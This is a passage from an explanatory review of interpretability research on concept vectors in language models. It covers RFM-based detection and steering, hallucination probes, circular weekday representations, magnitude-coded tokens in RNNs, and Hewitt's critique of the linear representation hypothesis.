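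Invariant vectors could strengthen a task that was already present, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. A vector can therefore represent a concept consistently across formats and still have little causal effect where researchers want it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two explanations. The invariant heads may detect the task while the causal heads carry it out, or the invariant heads may be a backup that the model rarely uses.

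### One method for both jobs

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to find directions for detection and for steering. The method is based on the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a nonlinear classifier that learns which directions matter for its predictions. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who later steered models towards 512 concepts, list it among their methods for computing vectors. For one layer, the method works as follows.

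1. Collect activation vectors xᵢ with labels yᵢ, which are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Define the similarity of two activation vectors as K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L). L controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. M is a table of weights that starts as the identity matrix, so all directions count equally.
3. Fit a predictor f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢK(z, xᵢ), choosing the numbers αᵢ so that f reproduces the labels of the training examples.
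4. Compute the gradient of f at each training example. It points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest.
5. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and make the average of the results the new M.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction that affects the predictions most. Its sign comes from the labels.

Suppose the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then M is [[9, 0], [0, 1]], and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first neuron counts as a distance of 3, while the same difference in the second neuron counts as 1. The classifier is therefore more sensitive to differences along the direction that was useful in the previous round.

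This procedure doesn't remove the conflict between detection and steering. If the predictor were linear, its gradient would equal its weights everywhere, so the concept vector would be an ordinary filter. But a filter can still steer a model. In the two-neuron example, the detector raised the concept by 0.71 per unit, so a strong enough push would work, with more side effects. Beaglehole and colleagues set the strength separately for each concept and model. They report steering models towards different human and programming languages and Shakespearean English, and combining concepts by adding their vectors. These successes are compatible with the results of Sadeghi and Becker, who compared directions at equal side effects.

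UC San Diego reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer in the group's later paper in *Science*, though the researchers could not test closed models such as Claude. AxBench does not show this trend, since the mean difference scored about 0.24 on both of its model sizes, but that is only one comparison.

### Concept vectors as monitors

A monitor only has to detect a concept, so it can use several directions at once. Beaglehole and colleagues took one or more RFM vectors from every layer, computed the activation's dot product with each, and trained a second predictor on these dot products. They tested these detectors on hallucinations, meaning made-up or unsupported claims. The table gives the detectors' accuracy using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

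| Detector | HaluEval, question answering | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| RFM at every layer, combined with another RFM | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Linear regression in both steps | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| Logistic regression in both steps | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8% | 57.8% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B itself | 60.0% | 54.3% |

RFM had only a small advantage over linear methods on HaluEval. The differences on FAVA are hard to interpret because most accuracies there are uncertain by about 4 percentage points. Combining layers can help more. It raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 71.0 to 81.8 per cent when the researchers applied detectors from the question-answering task to HaluEval's general examples.

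The large gap between the detectors and the prompted models on HaluEval may mean that activations contain information that is missing from the models' answers. But the detectors were trained on 12,051 labelled examples from the same benchmark, so they could also have picked up quirks of its hallucinated answers. A test on real mistakes from another source would help distinguish these explanations.

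Detection is also harder in real use, where the concept may be much rarer than in a test in which half of the examples contain it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and a monitor catches 90 of these but also flags 1 per cent of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Wu and colleagues tested detectors under similar conditions by adding thousands of negative examples, so that only about 1 per cent were positive. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of positive examples caught. For the mean difference at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

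Different directions suit detection and steering, so one option is to use a detector to decide when to steer and a mean difference to do the steering. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 factual questions, with a prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer and five random alternatives. The vector for "unknown" was the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the average on questions where at least one was.

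Adding the "unknown" vector to every question made the models decline more often where they had given an uncertain wrong answer, meaning one repeated in at most two of the alternatives. The rate of declining rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random vectors with the same side effects. For confident wrong answers, repeated at least four times, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points. This is less surprising because the model had already declined in 68 to 92 per cent of the questions without a correct answer that were used to compute the vector, so the vector mainly represents the difference between declining and answering correctly.

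Steering also made the models decline some questions they had answered correctly. Steering only on questions flagged by a probe reduced this loss from 7.5 to 2.5 per cent of correct answers in Llama and kept 65 per cent of the benefit for uncertain errors. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3.0 to 0.8 per cent, with 84 per cent of the benefit kept. In Gemma, using the probe preserved only one correct answer. For this concept, steering with the probe's direction worked nearly as well as steering with the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma.

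A simpler signal was about as useful as the probe for deciding when to steer. The researchers flagged questions where the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer were spread over many options. In Llama, this kept 90 per cent of the benefit with 46 per cent of the downside. The probe balanced benefit and downside better in Qwen, and the two signals were almost equal in Gemma.

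## Concepts that one direction does not capture

Detection and steering may work best with different directions, but both usually assume that a concept has a single direction and that moving further along it gives more of the concept. Some concepts need at least two dimensions, however, and in some networks what a direction represents depends on how far along it the activation lies.

### Seven days on a circle

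Weekdays are the standard example of a concept that needs two dimensions. Monday follows Sunday, and a straight line can't show this because its two ends are far apart. Suppose a language model instead spaces the days evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 360 / 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
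| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

The first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Tilting the axis separates them, but on any single axis, some neighbouring days are further apart than some days that aren't neighbours.

On this circle, "two days later" is a rotation of 102.9 degrees, and adding the same vector to every day cannot reproduce it. Getting from Monday to Wednesday requires adding (−1.22, 0.97), while getting from Saturday to Monday requires adding (1.22, 0.97). The displacements from all seven starting days average to exactly zero, so computing a mean difference would not give a direction for "two days later". Steering towards a single day can also fail. Adding the vector for Friday to the activation for Monday gives (0.10, −0.43), which points halfway between Saturday and Sunday.

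Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for weekdays and months in several language models, including Llama and GPT-2. At many layers, the circle lay in the first two principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the activations for the day or month. They gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 prompts such as "Four months from January is". These tasks require modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. If Monday is 0 and Saturday is 5, two days after Saturday is 7, which wraps around to 0, or Monday.

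To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers edited the part of the activation that gives the starting day's position on it. When they moved Monday to another day's position, the answer shifted towards the correct answer for that day. But a circle in the activations doesn't by itself show that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 also has the circles, and its accuracy on both tasks was very low.

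### Spokes instead of a ring

Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early time moves the activation slightly towards the previous day on the circle, and mentioning a late time moves it towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days also have a meaning, such as late on Monday evening. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for each day over simple sentences, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation around the curve in equal steps at layer 2.

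The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. A small change at layer 2 had the least effect on layer 28 at the seven days, and the effect stayed small along a line running outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that small changes also have little effect around activations that real inputs produce, which suggests that real inputs rarely produce the points between the spokes. Activations from 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday support this, since they clustered along the spokes with few in between.

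Time of day had its own direction. For sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, stating a time turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as words such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. When the model had to predict the hour of a train on Wednesday, moving the activation around the circle had almost no effect, but moving it along the part of the early-to-late direction that lies off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

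Gupta and colleagues also tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Changing how strongly the sentence favoured one day moved the activation mainly along the spokes. This fits the ordinary linear account, in which the activation contains less of the "Monday" vector when the model's confidence in Monday is lower. Weekdays may therefore be closer to seven concept vectors that share a plane than to one continuous quantity.

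The result depends on the layer. When the researchers steered at layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed much more smoothly, as another 2026 study had found. Because the names of the days are separate words, a continuous representation could also look discrete in the output. Excluding the day names from the measurement weakened the sevenfold pattern but didn't remove it.

There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so the seven spokes are weak evidence about concepts with more obvious intermediate values, such as numbers and beliefs. Gupta and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on a helix. A helix combines a circle with a straight axis, so it can represent both a repeating cycle and overall size. Other researchers have studied representations of belief. A belief about which of three things is true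 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it takes two dimensions to describe.

Researchers also need to check why a shape appears. Gupta and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace such shapes to statistical regularities in the training data. January and February, for example, might end up close together simply because they occur in similar texts. A third study they cite found that models represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle in their calculations.

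If a concept occupies a plane, removing one direction leaves part of the concept behind. In the example, setting the first coordinate to zero still leaves a second coordinate of 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. To remove the whole concept, the researcher has to project out two perpendicular axes that span the plane. Multi-dimensional concepts therefore require more careful tools, but most of the linear account still applies, since this is the same linear edit as before with one more dimension.

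### Several tokens along one direction

A network can also store different things along the same direction at different scales, which is a more serious problem for the idea that each concept has its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network, to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks learned to distinguish the tokens' positions by the magnitude of their representations, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

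An example with a single neuron shows how such a code can work. Let token A be 1 and token B be −1. The neuron stores the sum of the first token times 1, the second times 0.3 and the third times 0.1, so the sequence ABA becomes 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The network can decode the tokens in order from the sign of this number. Since 0.8 is positive, the first token is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 1 leaves −0.2, so the second token is B. Subtracting B's contribution of −0.3 leaves 0.1, so the third is A.

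A linear probe can't read the second token from this neuron. The eight possible sequences have these values:

| Value | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
| Second token | B | B | A | A | B | B | A | A |

No single threshold separates the As from the Bs in the last row, although the network can recover every token. The steering strength also determines which token changes. Starting from AAA, subtracting 0.2 changes only the third token, subtracting 0.6 only the second, and subtracting 2 only the first. If intensity scaled a concept's vector, a larger step would instead give more of the same concept.

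Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every feature a network uses. The counterexample is convincing but narrow. Networks with 48 or 64 neurons learned only the magnitude solution. Those with 128, 512 or 1,024 learned a separate linear subspace for each position, though the researchers found that these networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. Language models are far larger, so they may have less need to store tokens by magnitude. But Csordás and colleagues point out that causal analyses of neural networks typically intervene only on linear representations, so they could easily miss a similar code in a large model.

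### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for failures of the hypothesis in common language models and with common steering goals. He first trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, adding α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. One task is to write a reply that another language model judges negative in tone.

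Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent with a likelihood objective and a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In general, an objective of this kind for four tasks looks like this:

minimise Σᵢ [−log p(yᵢ | a + αᵢv) + β KLᵢ]

Here yᵢ is a desired reply for task i, KLᵢ is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering, and β is the weight of this penalty.

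In the experiment, applying Hewitt's vector at a different strength produces a different behaviour. This contradicts the claim that a concept's intensity corresponds to the scale of its vector, because doubling the strength of a vector for negative sentiment should then make the reply more negative.

Rectifiers in later layers could produce such an effect. If s is the strength along v, three of them can compute

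max(0, s − 0.5) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 1.5)

This is 0.5 at s = 1, and zero whenever s is below 0.5 or above 1.5. Three more rectifiers with thresholds 1 higher would together respond only around s = 2. Any large network has many nonlinear neurons, so we should expect that such a direction can exist. It is more surprising that gradient descent finds one for four ordinary tasks at once.

Part of the effect could also occur without any nonlinear neurons, because the most likely word depends on which logit is highest. Suppose three words have the logits 4, 2 + s and −3 + 2s at steering strength s. Each logit is linear in s, but the first word has the highest logit at s = 0, the second at s = 3 and the third at s = 8. This explanation works less well for negative sentiment, since a reply can be negative and show another behavior at the same time. If the negative tone disappears at the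 other three strengths, changes in which word has the highest logit are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Strength is also an imperfect measure of how steering changes an activation. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues for describing steering with two numbers, an angle and a length. A perpendicular vector half as long as the activation turns it by 27 degrees, but one four times as long as the activation turns it by only 76. The angle grows more slowly as strength increases, which may explain why an effect levels off at high strengths. But the activation keeps turning towards v, so the angle alone doesn't explain a switch between unrelated tasks.

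### Adding two vectors

In Hewitt's second experiment, two vectors each steer the model toward a different task, but their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. This contradicts the claim that concepts combine by addition. Under that claim, adding a vector for negative sentiment to one for French should produce negative replies in French.

The sum of two vectors can have an effect that neither has alone. In the earlier example, the "Austin" feature became active only when both "Texas" and "capital" were present. Austin is a sensible result of combining those two concepts, whereas the effect in Hewitt's experiment is unrelated to the concepts combined.

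According to Hewitt, Hong and others (2026) and van der Weij and others (2024) had already found it difficult to steer with several ordinary concept vectors at once, though both offered ways to improve the results. Van der Weij and others had little success merging several vectors into one, but adding each vector at a different place in the model looked promising. Beaglehole and others, however, reported combining concepts successfully by simple addition.

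Two simpler problems could account for many of these difficulties, which Hewitt reads as signs that the linear hypothesis fails. The first is overlap between concept vectors, which halved the readings in the superposition example when two concepts were present together. The second is the total length of the added vectors. Four perpendicular vectors, each half as long as the activation, add up to a vector as long as the activation. After this sum is added to the activation and the result is normalised, only 71 per cent of the original content remains, which alone may make the model write worse text. A fair test of addition would correct for the overlap and compare the sum with a random vector of the same length.

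### Does the model use these vectors?

A defender of the linear hypothesis can object that it concerns the directions a model itself uses, which may not include vectors trained by gradient descent. Hewitt optimised his vectors to produce the behaviour that challenges the hypothesis. The earlier debate about patching showed that such a search can find a direction that changes the output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

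Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call mean differences or sparse-autoencoder directions more natural than gradient-trained vectors. He describes averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces as odd objects too. He adds that gradient-trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality, and cites three studies in support. He says anyone who thinks naturalness is decisive should define it formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

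The claim about steering quality is disputed. On AxBench, the gradient-trained vector scored far below the mean difference, though the way the benchmark set the vector's strength may have contributed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean difference is the optimal vector for moving examples without a concept towards examples with it. The proof only covers where the activations end up, so a vector trained directly on the output could still steer better. Even if a vector steers well, that doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector's direction.

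Hewitt's doubt that other vectors are natural is better supported. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four steering methods on 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should rank high when a sparse autoencoder splits the vector into features. The right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no better than chance. But the autoencoder may have caused some of these failures, because its features change a lot between training runs and their names are often misleading.

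Naturalness can be defined in at least two testable ways. One definition requires ordinary inputs to shift the activations along the vector by the right amount. For Hewitt's vector, texts that show the first behaviour would have to lie about α₁ further along v than neutral texts, and texts that show the second about α₂ further. The other applies the sensitivity test that Gupta and colleagues used on weekdays. If adding α₂v moved the activation into a region where small changes have unusually large effects, that would suggest that real inputs rarely produce such activations. Hewitt has published his code, so other researchers could try both tests.

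If his vectors failed these tests, that would not refute the hypothesis as a claim about what models represent. The experiments would still matter for steering, because steering often takes activations outside their normal range. Doubling a vector's strength might not double its effect, and adding two vectors together might not produce both effects.

### What remains linear

Simple linear probes can still read circular concepts. In the weekday example, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. Similar probes identify the other days. Hewitt considers circles like those found by Engels and colleagues suited to linear reading and treats them as a mild exception. But a probe doesn't provide a single vector for "two days later", and linear reading fails altogether for the second token in the onion example.

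How much a counterexample matters also depends on what "linear" means. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch distinguishes three meanings in the literature. It can mean that word pairs that differ in one concept have parallel differences, that a linear classifier can predict the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept. His work with Park and Choe, described earlier, connects these ideas mathematically, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. Weekdays on a circle have no parallel difference for "two days later", yet a linear classifier can tell them apart. Hewitt's vectors steer the model at each chosen strength, so they fit the third meaning there, but other strengths and sums of the vectors can't be assumed to behave the same way.

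The hypothesis is easiest to defend in its weak form, which says only that some concepts are linear. Hewitt accepts that his constructions don't rule this out, but he objects that linear behaviour in some contexts is an interesting approximation and too weak a basis for interpretability or safety work. His objection is reasonable, because researchers can't use the weak form to predict which vectors will behave linearly. They therefore need to retest a vector that works at strength 0.1 at 0.2, and again alongside any other vector they plan to add.
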